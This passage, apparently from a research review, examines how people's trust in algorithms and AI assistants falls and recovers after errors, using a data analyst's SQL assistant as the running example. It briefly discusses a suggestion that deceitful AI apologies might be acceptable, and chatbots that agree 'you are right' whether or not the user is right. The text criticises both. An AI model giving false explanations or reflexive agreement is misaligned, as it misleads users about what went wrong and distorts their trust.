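In the field data, patients may have reacted more strongly to their own mistakes because those mistakes were bigger. They may override the algorithm on difficult days, such as after an unusual meal, and make worse mistakes then than the algorithm makes on ordinary days. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled laboratory experiment. People reacted more strongly to algorithms' mistakes in one-shot decisions, as in the 2015 studies, but more strongly to human mistakes in repeated decisions, as the patients had. Lin and colleagues conclude that performance feedback is not the fundamental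 cause of algorithm aversion and may increase the use of algorithms when people deal with them repeatedly.

One possible reason is that people making a binding choice must commit to one forecaster, while people choosing repeatedly can try the algorithm again and lose little if it errs. Experience may also matter. Under the benchmark in the previous section, a patient who has followed hundreds of good recommendations should hardly lower her estimate of their reliability after one bad one. Experiments with forecasting advice over many rounds can separate these possibilities better than a single choice can.

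The analyst's position is closer to the patient's, since she chooses again with every query. That makes permanent abandonment after a single error less likely than the 2015 results suggest. However, the patients were influenced most by their own mistakes, and an analyst may never find out that her own query was wrong, whereas a patient can measure her blood sugar after her own bad dose.

### Why people might forgive machines less

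A common explanation for algorithm aversion is that people expect machines to be perfect. The 2015 studies contain some support for this. Without having seen any forecasts, participants in Study 3b expected the model to get 61% of the airline ranks exactly right, but it got only 12%. Someone who expects near-perfection will take ordinary errors as a sign that the model is broken.

Dietvorst and colleagues tested a different version of the idea, in which people accept that the algorithm is better on average but choose the human as the likelier source of a perfect forecast. The data did not fit. In every group, people thought the model more likely than the human to be exactly right. Among the 795 people in Study 3b who thought so individually, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. The fall of eight points needs another cause, although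 disappointed expectations could still be part of it. (Blatant mistakes that no person would make are another candidate.)

A second explanation is that people think humans learn from their mistakes and algorithms don't. Participants in the 2015 studies rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers avoided algorithmic advice partly because of this belief, and that drawing attention to an algorithm's ability to learn reduced the aversion. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) supports these findings with five studies in which 1,167 people made financial or health-related decisions with money at stake and used an algorithm more when it was labelled as "learning".

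If people learn from their mistakes and an assistant does not, analysts have good reason to treat them differently, because past errors are a better guide to future performance when nothing has changed. Reich and colleagues describe the assumption that algorithms don't learn as often faulty, but whether it is faulty for a particular data-analysis assistant depends on how the company has set it up. If nobody records a correction where the assistant will read it, the assistant may join the same two tables in the same way next month, while a junior colleague would probably remember the mistake. Telling analysts that such an assistant learns would increase their use of it by giving them a false belief. The useful intervention is to store the correction and then show analysts that the kitchen query now returns a total of $1,000.

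People may also penalize algorithms for errors more because they are new than because they are machines. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) gave 1,199 people across two studies short accounts of identical mistakes. In one account, either an admissions officer or a computer program had to pick out 30 students who would fail to graduate, and missed 16 of them. Some participants read that human officers had done this job at the college for ten years and that about 85% of colleges used them. Others read the same about algorithms.

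People judged the algorithm's error more harshly than the human's when humans conventionally did the task. When algorithms conventionally did it, the difference shrank or disappeared, and in recommendations for future use, the error counted more against the human. Participants judged fictional organisations and had nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the workplace. Its direction still matters because analysts in some companies already get their numbers from the assistant by default. At Anthropic, where Claude handles nearly all internal business queries, an analyst who insists on writing SQL by hand may be the one who has to justify a mistake.

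### Aversion and justified withdrawal

An analyst who stops using an assistant that performs worse than she does is calibrating her reliance, not showing algorithm aversion. Some cases are harder to judge because she has to decide from the evidence she has, which can be misleading.

Suppose an analyst expects an AI assistant to be right 90% of the time and gives that estimate as much weight as ten observed answers. Seeing one error lowers her estimate to 82%. If an audit has shown that she is right 85% of the time by hand, and accuracy is all that matters, she should now write her own queries. If the assistant's true accuracy is 95%, she has avoided the better option after seeing it err, which fits the definition of algorithm aversion. Yet she reasoned correctly. She chose the less accurate method because she had seen too few of the assistant's answers, and more evidence would fix that. Too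 little evidence would not explain the choice of someone who had verified 500 answers, found 475 right, and still switched to a method that is right 85% of the time.

In Study 1 of the 2015 studies, 29 of the 90 people who saw both forecasters did not see the model win over the 15 rounds. They had read that the model was based on data from hundreds of students, which was a reason to trust it anyway, but betting on themselves was not clearly irrational. In the airline studies, where the model's errors were about half the size of the humans', only about one person in eleven did not see it win. The share choosing the model also fell much less in those studies, by 13 to 15 percentage points compared with about 40 in Study 1. We would expect this if people responded partly to the strength of the evidence, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and pay, so the comparison is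 only suggestive.

The 2015 studies also didn't test an advantage over people as large as a very accurate assistant might have. Dietvorst and colleagues say that people would presumably keep using an algorithm after seeing it err if it were superior enough, but they don't know how superior it would have to be. Their MBA model missed its five-percentile target more than 80% of the time, so participants saw it fail repeatedly, whereas an analyst with a good assistant sees an occasional failure among many correct answers.

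An analyst who was right to stop using an assistant can also become averse without changing her behaviour. Someone who gave up the assistant that Ipeirotis and Zheng tested in spring 2025 had reason to, but if she still refuses to use any assistant at the end of 2026, she is relying on evidence about a system that may no longer exist. Research described in Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* suggests that this happens because people who don't follow an algorithm's recommendations miss chances to observe how accurate it is. An analyst who keeps using a bad assistant will eventually see more errors, whereas one who has dropped a good assistant won't learn that it is good unless she goes back and tests it.

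### What changes when the output is a query

In the forecasting studies, nobody could fix the algorithm's errors. If the model places a student at the 70th percentile and she finishes at the 48th, there is usually no faulty step to find, because her success depended on things that were not in the application. The kitchen total, by contrast, is wrong because of a mistake in the query that the analyst can see and fix.

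People may be more willing to keep using an imperfect tool if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let some participants adjust an algorithm's forecasts. Those participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm, and performed better as a result, even when they could make only very small adjustments. A later replication on two online platforms, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, only partly confirmed the effect. If the effect holds, analysts who can edit an assistant's SQL should be less likely to abandon the assistant than those who receive only a chart.

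More importantly, the analyst doesn't have to choose between accepting the assistant's answers and doing without it. She can have it write the query and then check the result. Suppose that writing a query by hand takes 40 minutes, that the assistant needs 2, and that a 9-minute check finds every error. When the check finds one, she writes the query herself. With an error rate of 18%, the average time is:

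2 + 9 + 0.18 × 40 = about 18 minutes

That is less than half the time of working by hand. On these figures, the assistant would save time unless it was wrong more than about 72% of the time. So an analyst may be wrong to drop the assistant even if she is right that she is more accurate. In the comparison that Dietvorst and colleagues set up, the more accurate forecaster is the better choice, but the analyst also has to consider the time the assistant saves her.

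The result depends heavily on how many errors the check catches. For the annual report figure, an uncaught error wastes 600 minutes. Suppose the check catches only 60% of errors and the analyst is right 98% of the time by hand. Working by hand then takes 52 minutes on average, including the time she can expect to lose to her own mistakes. Using the assistant takes about 60 minutes, because roughly 7% of its answers are wrong and she doesn't catch them. She should write this query herself, though she might sensibly keep using the assistant for everything else. Logs that count only how often she uses the assistant would show a fall after the error, which a researcher could easily mistake for aversion.

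The analyst also seldom knows how often the assistant makes mistakes, or how often she does. She may remember one embarrassing total out of 200 answers, but she verified only six of them. She could test the assistant on 20 old questions from her own work whose answers someone has already reconciled with the ledger, and redo a few by hand without looking at the earlier query. That would take a day or two and give her evidence about the accuracy of both before she chooses between the assistant and working by hand.

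## How trust returns after an error

Suppose the analyst keeps using the assistant after the kitchen error, and a month later her trust in it is back to four out of five, where it was before. She is well calibrated if the assistant's work since the error justifies that trust, and overtrusts it otherwise. Her rating is the same in both cases, so we need to know what made it rise.

### Three reasons trust can rise

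She may have checked later answers and found them correct. She may have stopped thinking about order 103 without learning anything new about the assistant. Or something the assistant wrote, such as an apology or an explanation, may have reassured her.

The Beta-Bernoulli benchmark gives a rough check on whether correct answers alone explain an analyst's recovered trust. If she initially put the assistant's chance of being correct at 0.9, and gave that belief the weight of ten answers, she needs nine verified correct answers to make up for one error. After two, her estimate should be only about 0.85. If it is already back at 0.9 by then, forgetting or reassurance probably explains the rest of the recovery.

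An experiment can separate the three causes by varying one thing at a time:

| Cause of the rise | What researchers would vary | What they should see |
|---|---|---|
| Later correct answers | The assistant's accuracy after the error | Trust rises only if the later answers are good |
| Fading memory | How long people go without using the assistant | Trust rises during the break, even for a bad assistant |
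| Reassurance | What the assistant writes after the error | Trust differs between groups that saw the same answers |

In everyday use the causes of recovery overlap, because new answers give users evidence and also make them forget older answers. If a user's trust follows the delta rule at the fast rate of 0.35, an error lowers it from 0.9 to 0.59, and four correct answers bring it back above 0.9. By then she has also forgotten most of the error, which is sensible if the assistant has changed since, but risky if it still joins tables in the same way.

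### Good advice after a bad start

In the flood-protection experiment by Leffrang and colleagues, 87 people made ten forecasts of river levels, with advice that was badly wrong in the first round and good in the other nine. The researchers expected people to turn away from an algorithm more than from a human expert at first, and then to return to it faster.

They found no sign of the extra punishment. Between the first and second rounds, the change in the weight of advice differed between the two groups by 0.007, or by −0.076 after adjustment for participants' initial expectations. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the first is roughly −0.26 to 0.28, and the average weight in the experiment was only 0.36, so a serious penalty for the algorithm could have gone undetected.

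The second prediction had more support. From round 2 to round 10, the weight people gave the algorithm rose by 0.28 more than the weight they gave the human expert (p < 0.10), or by 0.32 more after adjusting for expectations (p < 0.05). This result is based on 76 people and two of the ten rounds, so chance variation in the last forecast could explain much of it.

Participants were right to use the advice more, since it was good from round 2 onward and they saw the true water level each time. But the gap between the groups was not justified, because both saw identical forecasts. It seems more likely that the expert group was too slow to trust the advice again than that the algorithm group became too trusting, since the average weights of 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert are both low for good advice.

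The design limits what we can conclude about recovery. The researchers placed the error before any trust had formed, and they also gave the bad forecast to every participant. Without a group that didn't see it, we can't tell whether people were recovering from the error or gradually coming to trust a good algorithm, as they might have done anyway. Leffrang and colleagues suggest that people may forget an old failure and judge by recent performance. That is possible, but the advice was good in every later round, so trust gained from that advice would produce the same curve.

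In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (2021), Filiz, Judek and colleagues followed people for longer. In November 2020, 143 students at a German university predicted 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall. Each time, they could make the forecast themselves or delegate it to an algorithm, and a correct forecast earned €0.50 either way. The researchers told them that the algorithm was right 70% of the time and checked their understanding with test questions. The price history contained no useful pattern, so a student relying on intuition would be right about half the time. Over the 40 forecasts, always delegating would earn €14 on average and guessing €10.

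Only 28% of the students delegated in the first round, before they had seen the algorithm do anything. The share averaged 25% over the first five rounds, 42% over the next five and 51% over the last five. Nearly all the growth came in the first half. In the last five rounds, 79 students delegated more often than in the first five, 17 less often and 47 equally often.

This growth was justified and should have gone further, since delegating was the best choice from the start. Students could also match the algorithm by doing its calculations on paper, but only five did so consistently. The growth isn't quite recovery from an error, because students were reluctant to delegate before they had seen any error. After every round, they saw what they had earned and what they would have earned by always delegating, so they were learning about their own forecasting as much as about the algorithm.

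That feedback was noisy, because someone who guesses for ten rounds has about a 24% chance of doing at least as well as an algorithm that is right 70% of the time. Over 40 rounds, the chance falls to about 4%. Bad luck can explain some of the slow start, but very little of why students still made nearly half of the forecasts themselves at the end.

### When the advice stays bad

Trusting an advisor again after an error is a mistake if the advisor has not improved. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, Chacón Hiriart, Kausel and Reyes Torres (2022) ran two studies outside the laboratory that included inaccurate advisors. Across both, 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days, with advice from either an algorithm or a human. Throughout that period, people used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human.

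The researchers describe the penalty as logarithmic, strong at first and then fading. On a logarithmic curve, people's use of the algorithm would keep falling, but more and more slowly, rather than recover. Suppose the weight they give to the algorithm starts at 0.40 on the first day and falls to 0.365 by the second. It would be about 0.29 on the ninth day and would take until the eighteenth to fall another 0.035. Chacón Hiriart and colleagues say that advice-taking tends to stabilise as the days go by, which fits a levelling off better than a return to the starting point.

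People were right to use inaccurate advice less, but they were wrong to treat the human advisor more leniently than the algorithm for the same performance. This comparison doesn't show whether they were too harsh on the algorithm or too lenient with the human.

A later experiment suggests that technical training affects how people respond to errors. In *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* (Chacon, Reyes and Kausel, 2025), 427 people predicted exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days. Engineers used inaccurate algorithms less and less over time, and this trend differed significantly from that of non-engineers. The difference also depended on whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. Engineers may be better at noticing that a forecast is consistently off, which would be good calibration. They may also be less patient with a faulty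 machine than with a faulty person, as the effect of the advice's source suggests. Data analysts probably resemble the engineers more than they resemble the general public, so a data team may keep reducing its use of a poor assistant after use in other departments has levelled off.

| Study | People and task | Advice after the first error | Use of the algorithm | Did accuracy justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
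| Leffrang and colleagues | 87 people, 10 river-level forecasts | Good | Rose more than use of a human expert | The rise, yes; the gap between advisors, no |
| Filiz and colleagues | 143 students, 40 share-price forecasts | Right 70% of the time | Rose from 25% to 51% of choices | Yes, and a larger rise would have been better |
| Chacón Hiriart and colleagues | 401 people, 18 days of financial predictions | Inaccurate, in the relevant groups | Fell fast, then levelled off | The fall, yes; the milder treatment of humans, no |
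| Chacon and colleagues | 427 people, 9 days of exchange-rate or temperature predictions | Inaccurate | Fell over time among engineers | A fall, yes |

The quality of the later advice helps explain these apparently contradictory results. People used the algorithm more when it was performing well than when it was performing badly. People's options also differed between tasks. The German students had to choose between the algorithm and their own guess, which tends to bring out overconfidence, while participants in the other three studies could combine the advice with their own forecast.

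But people can't track accuracy they haven't seen. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao showed participants an algorithm's forecast of a stock price and then let them submit any number they liked. Without a practice stage, participants relied about equally on high-performing and low-performing algorithms. An analyst who never compares the assistant's totals with the ledger is in much the same position, so her trust could recover as easily with a bad assistant as with a good one.

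None of these studies isolates the effect of fading memory. That would require showing some participants an error, giving them no new advice for a few weeks, and then measuring their trust again. Participants also couldn't check the advice before deciding how much to use it, so the studies can't show whether people who return to heavy use have also stopped checking, which is the more important question for an analyst.

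### Visible improvement

If people lose trust in algorithms after errors because they think algorithms can't learn, then watching one improve should help restore that trust. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Watch Me Improve* with 452 online workers in the United States, who played the manager of a call centre and forecast the number of incoming calls. They made eight practice forecasts and a ninth that affected their pay. Some participants saw an advisor's estimates throughout practice, while others first saw them in the ninth round.

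One version of the advisor improved during practice, with its error falling from 12.0% in the first round to 4.5% in the eighth. The other's error stayed around 5.5% on average and was also 4.5% in the eighth. The table gives the average weight people put on the advice in the ninth round.

| Advisor | Presented as an algorithm | Presented as a human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen during practice | 0.75 | 0.58 |
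| Seen, not improving | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Seen, improving | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Berger and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm err without improving gave its advice far less weight than people who had never seen it perform. An algorithm that improved kept most of its influence, even though its average error during practice was higher (6.3% against 5.5%). Improvement made no difference to the weight people gave a human expert's advice. The researchers conclude that showing an algorithm can learn offsets the harm done by seeing it err.

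The size of the weights suggests a kinder view of the participants. Before the experiment, the researchers had a separate group make similar forecasts, and its average error was 5.5%, the same as the steady advisor's. When two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best policy is to average them, which is a weight of 0.5. More generally, if typical errors are proportional to the spread of each forecaster's mistakes, the best weight is:

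weight on advice = own error² ÷ (own error² + advisor's error²)

For an advisor whose error has fallen to 4.5%, this gives 0.60. Participants gave the improving algorithm 0.64 and the steady one 0.40, both close to the ideal. The group that had never seen the algorithm's record was furthest from the ideal, giving it 0.75. Accuracy can't explain why people gave a steady human expert 0.64 for the same estimates as the steady algorithm, although the difference between the two was only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

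Labelling an algorithm as "learning" also increases its use, although the label is only a claim and, unlike a demonstration of this kind, gives people no evidence. In the experiments in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, use of labelled algorithms grew more than use of unlabelled ones once the accuracy of the advice improved beyond a certain threshold. The label may help people notice real improvement as well as reassure them. A monthly record of how often the assistant's joins were wrong would help an analyst notice real improvement without the label's reassurance.

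### Apologies, denials, promises and updates

To measure reassurance on its own, researchers have to give people different messages and then identical answers. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, did this with 300 people and a simulated AI that identified either shapes or animals. The experiment had three phases of ten images each:

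1. The AI identified eight of the ten correctly.
2. It identified two of the ten correctly.
3. After a message, or no message, it again identified eight correctly.

Half of the images showed familiar things, such as a rectangle or a cat, so participants could see whether the AI was right. The other half showed invented shapes or obscure animals such as the markhor, and nobody told participants the correct answer. An analyst is in a similar position if she knows last month's revenue by heart but can't tell at a glance whether a three-table join is correct.

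Between the second and third phases, four groups each read a different message: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or an announcement that the AI's underlying model had been updated. A fifth group read nothing. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each phase.

When the AI went from eight correct answers to two, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. After the third phase, people in both tasks who had read about an update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than people who had read nothing, a difference about as large as the earlier drop. The announcement raised trust above its level in the first phase, though the AI was no more accurate than it had been then.

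The announcement was partly accurate, because the AI did improve after it. But the other participants saw the same improvement, so the extra trust came from the message. Some participants said they had assumed an updated model would make better judgements. That is a reasonable assumption about a real update, but the news alone gives an analyst no reason to think the new model joins her tables correctly.

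Pareek and colleagues count the apology as effective too, and some participants said that the AI seemed regretful and deserved a second chance. But they report a significant advantage for the apology only over the denial, by a little under 0.6 points. The denial did worst because participants had seen the mistakes and found it deceptive. One asked, "Who is to blame if not it?!" The promise did about as well as silence.

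People gave these ratings after ten more answers, so the ratings reflect both the message and the evidence that followed it. Some people who accepted the apology withdrew their trust again when the AI failed to recognise a cow. People also adjusted their trust from one image to the next. The odds that they would accept an answer about an unfamiliar image were about 1.6 times as high if the AI had just identified a familiar one correctly.

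### Who takes the blame

The results on apologies are harder to reconcile when the apology also gives a cause. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a 2026 study in the journal *AI & Society*, had people estimate weights or rate attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, participants saw accurate estimates before a large error, which is closer to an analyst's experience than an error in the first round. The advisor then said nothing, simply apologised, or apologised and gave an internal or external reason. An internal reason was that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image. An external reason was that the information people had fed into it lacked similar images.

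After an AI erred and apologised, people reduced the weight they gave its advice by 0.45, compared with 0.34 for a human expert. A simple apology from the AI restored neither reliance nor stated confidence. When the task had an objective answer, an apology that gave an external reason for the error restored reliance better than one that gave an internal reason. In several comparisons, reliance changed but stated confidence did not, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect.

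Other research favours accepting blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a study of voice assistants by Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022), people thought agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. Which approach works better may depend on how human the system seems. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, an experiment by Kim and Song, 193 people made stock-market choices with an artificial agent. Pareek and colleagues report that accepting blame worked better for the agents designed to seem human, while blaming something external worked better for the others. A data-analysis assistant that chats in the first person but returns SQL falls somewhere in between, so these results don't settle which apology its users would prefer.

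Calibrated trust depends more on whether the stated cause is true and has been fixed. The message "The notes on the orders table were out of date, and the data team has now corrected them" would justify some recovery of trust if the analyst could confirm it. If the notes were fine and the model had written a bad join, the same message would restore her trust by misleading her. In its summary of the *AI & Society* study, OwnYourAI acknowledges this problem but suggests that deceitful apologies might be permissible in some settings, such as keeping users of a navigation aid calm. That exception seems unlikely to apply to data analysis, where a false explanation sends the analyst looking for the wrong fault next time.

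*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists three things that apologies do between people: they give emotional support, regulate social relations and exchange information. Only the information can help an analyst judge the answer to the next query, yet the other two also seem to affect trust in machines. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* reports an experiment in which apologies worked better on people who ascribed more conscious experience to the robot, even though that belief has no bearing on how often the robot makes mistakes.

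These messages become less effective with repetition. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises robot research in which apologies, explanations and promises restored less trust as failures accumulated, and in which a broken promise reduced trust more than simpler attempts at repair did. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a test by Esterwood and Robert in which none of several repair strategies brought trust back to its earlier level. Pareek's participants saw only one bad phase and one message, so the update announcement may not have the same large effect after a second bad phase. This decline is encouraging for calibration, because users who have heard three apologies for the same kind of error ought to give the fourth very little weight.

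### What an explanation adds

An explanation should be more useful than an apology because people can learn from it when to expect the next error. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) tested explanations with 294 South Korean adults with experience investing in funds. Participants received advice from a human or an AI in three rounds and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. One group received accurate advice throughout. In the other two groups, the recommended fund lost money in the second round, and one of these groups then read an explanation.

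Trust fell sharply after the error. Han and Ko report that it recovered more between the second and third rounds among people who had read the explanation, and they conclude that explanations repair trust. Their averages for the first and last rounds make this less convincing:

| Group | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
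| Error, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |

The two groups that experienced the error finished only 0.02 points apart, so if trust rose more in the explanation group, it must have been lower there after the error. The explanation can't have caused that lower trust, because participants gave their second rating before they read the explanation. A group that happens to give unusually low ratings will also tend to rise more anyway. One of Han and Ko's peer reviewers raised a similar doubt, noting that trust seemed to recover fully in every group and that the explanation might not matter by the third round.

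The group with accurate advice provides the comparison that the river-level experiment lacked. Trust in that group rose by 0.28 points over three rounds, perhaps because people became familiar with the task. Relative to that rise, the error had lowered trust by between 0.03 and 0.10 points by the end, so one more round of good advice had almost erased its effect. Trust in the AI and trust in the human followed similar paths, with no significant evidence that the error reduced trust in the AI more.

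Investors with greater financial knowledge lowered their trust more after the error, and their trust also recovered more strongly. Expert users may respond more to evidence, but the choices were hypothetical and the ratings self-reported. The explanation dealt mainly with the market, including a decline in biotech shares and the effect of global interest rates, and it recommended diversification. This might make a loss seem less like the advisor's fault. An explanation of a double-counted total would have to describe the fault in the query, since no outside event caused the error.

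*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 online workers to compare chatbot apologies after different kinds of mistake. They generally preferred apologies that explained what had gone wrong, but had no clear preference when the chatbot had made something up. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from a language-model assistant. They trusted it more when it admitted its mistakes than when it made no attempt at repair, and early admissions tended to work better. The researchers see this as important for calibration. Admitting a mistake can help a user find it, but higher trust is better calibrated only if the user trusted the assistant too little before.

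### "You are right, here is the corrected query"

When the analyst tells the assistant that it counted order 103 twice, the assistant may agree, apologise, explain that an order can contain several products, and write a new query that returns $1,000. This exchange takes about ten seconds and includes nearly everything that raised trust in the experiments. It also gives her a working query.

The apology is weak evidence. *Beyond bullshit*, a philosophical paper on chatbot apologies, argues that chatbots apologize because they echo the kinds of things people say. An assistant might write "you are right" just as readily if the analyst were wrong. She can test this by objecting to a total she has already reconciled with the ledger. If the assistant agrees that the correct total is a mistake, its agreement about order 103 is no evidence that she was right.

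The corrected query is better evidence, but it shows only that the assistant can repair a join once someone has pointed out the fault. The analyst needs to know how often it writes a faulty join when nobody has warned it, and an assistant that is excellent at repairs could still write faulty joins often.

Suppose she thinks the assistant is either careful, with 5% of its joins wrong, or careless, with 30% wrong, and considers both equally likely. Suppose also that either kind would fix a double count 98% of the time once she had described it. Her estimate should then change as follows:

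| What she has seen | Chance that the next join is wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.18 |
| The kitchen error | 0.26 |
| The kitchen error and its correction | 0.26 |
| The same, plus one new join that she verified as correct | 0.25 |
| The same, plus six new joins that she verified as correct | 0.17 |

The correction doesn't change her estimate because both kinds of assistant would have made it. Even if the careful kind fixed 99% of reported errors and the careless kind 90%, her estimate would fall by less than half a percentage point. Six correct joins that she checked without giving the assistant any hints change her estimate more than an apology would, however well written.

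The correction might make later queries safer if it is still in the conversation or someone has stored it for the assistant. Even then, a note about kitchen orders may not prevent a double count when the analyst joins customers to their support tickets. If she repeats the original question and gets $1,000, she learns that the assistant no longer makes this mistake, but little about how it handles other tables.

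The explanation can still help her even if she doesn't trust the assistant, because she can confirm it from the two tables and then knows which joins to check. To test whether the assistant has also improved, she could first make sure that at least one April order contains two garden products. She could then start a new conversation and ask for April sales from orders that included a garden product, without mentioning duplicates.

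## How often, when and how badly the assistant errs

How often an assistant errs has a clearer effect on analysts' stated trust and reliance than when it errs or how serious the errors are. Timing affects how much of the assistant's other work an analyst has seen. If she catches a double count on her first day, she has seen none, but after two months she may have seen dozens of correct totals. Severity ranges from a wrong total that wastes ten minutes to one that loses a contract. The results on timing and severity are less consistent, partly because researchers measured trust at different moments and often didn't measure how much analysts checked the assistant's work.

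### Frequent errors

Kahr and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology tested the effect of error frequency in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023). Participants estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases. For each case, they made an estimate alone, saw an AI's advice and then estimated again. The advice was accurate for some participants and inaccurate for others. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues extended the analysis and repeated the experiment in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (2024), with comparable results.

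People who received accurate advice trusted it more and relied on it more, and their stated trust rose over the 20 cases. Reliance did not decline over those cases, although some participants received poor advice throughout. It should have declined if each bad recommendation had made people rely on the advice a little less. They may instead have judged the advice based on the first few cases, by comparing it with their own estimates, and then kept their reliance roughly constant.

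Kahr and colleagues also found that trust in earlier cases predicted reliance in later ones, and that earlier reliance predicted later trust. An analyst who pastes the assistant's totals every morning may come to trust them more simply because she keeps using them. The correlation doesn't prove this, since some people may be more trusting and more reliant throughout.

The number of errors seems to matter more than which tasks they occur on. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants bid less to use the AI tool as the number of errors rose. Some participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex ones. Average bids did not differ significantly between the two groups ($0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones), although the researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage because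 they are more surprising. Participants' general expectations of AI did fall more after failures on simple diagrams. Participants had also just read a summary of how many diagrams had failed, which analysts hardly ever get.

Several errors in a row reduce trust more at first than a single error does. In a 60-person pilot reported in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), participants screened X-ray images of baggage with an AI that made either one mistake or three in a row. Agreement with the AI fell further in the group that saw three, but it returned to its earlier level in both groups once the AI was right again.

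People who often see errors also say they check more. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students, of whom 160 had repeatedly come across court cases that an AI had invented. Those students rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the 80 who had never come across one. But students who check more also find more invented cases, so the survey can't establish that seeing errors made them check more. The same problem arises when a company compares how often its analysts report errors with how often they check.

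### Rare errors

An error should surprise an analyst more when she expects errors to be rare. Suppose she gives her prior opinion of the assistant as much weight as ten observed answers. If she expects it to be wrong 10% of the time, seeing one error raises her estimate to 18%, whereas if she expects it to be wrong 1% of the time, one error raises her estimate to 10%. The second estimate rises tenfold but is still lower than the first, so she should check the assistant's work less in that case.

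She also has less reason to look for the error in the first place. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should check each answer if checking is a search that may or may not find the error. The longer she looks, the less each further minute is likely to turn up. The best checking time is:

checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Here q is the chance that the answer is wrong, κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error, c is the time an uncaught error wastes, and R is the time it takes to repair a caught error. When q is below q†, checking isn't worth the effort. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 minutes and R is 10 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%.

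| Assistant's error rate | Best checking time per answer | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

An assistant's error rate can fall from 10% to 1% without making the figures that reach the finance team any more accurate, because a sensible analyst responds by checking less. This holds only if she knows the error rate. If she believes it is 1% when it is really 10%, she checks each answer for less than a minute, and about 8.5% of the totals she passes on are wrong. Lijo tested this kind of overtrust in an AI reviewer, not in people. When the reviewer's instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked far fewer figures, and wrong ones got through in 22.5% of documents instead of none.

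Research on people who monitor machines is much older. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to detect any it missed. The system's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

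After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor, whereas textbook accounts of complacency tend to be about very reliable machines. The constancy therefore explains at least part of their inattention, and a wish to save effort efficiently doesn't easily explain why people would stop watching a system that fails often. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very well whether or not reliability varied.

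Most analysts are like the participants in the 1993 experiment who also had to steer. They check a total while preparing slides and answering messages, and if the assistant's accuracy never visibly changes, nothing prompts them to look harder. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The 1993 experiment measured whether people caught failures, and people can miss failures without reporting high trust. A distracted analyst can miss a double count even if she has always doubted the assistant.

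### Early and late errors

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. The algorithm erred either early or late in the series. Stated trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then recovered rapidly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and also recovered.

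The researchers suggest that people tolerate an occasional mistake more after a period of good performance. That reaction would be calibrated, since a longer good record is a reason to react less to one failure. However, finding a significant drop after early errors and no significant drop after late ones doesn't establish that the two drops differ. If they do, a trust survey would not have shown the difference, because both groups reported losing trust and only one acted on it.

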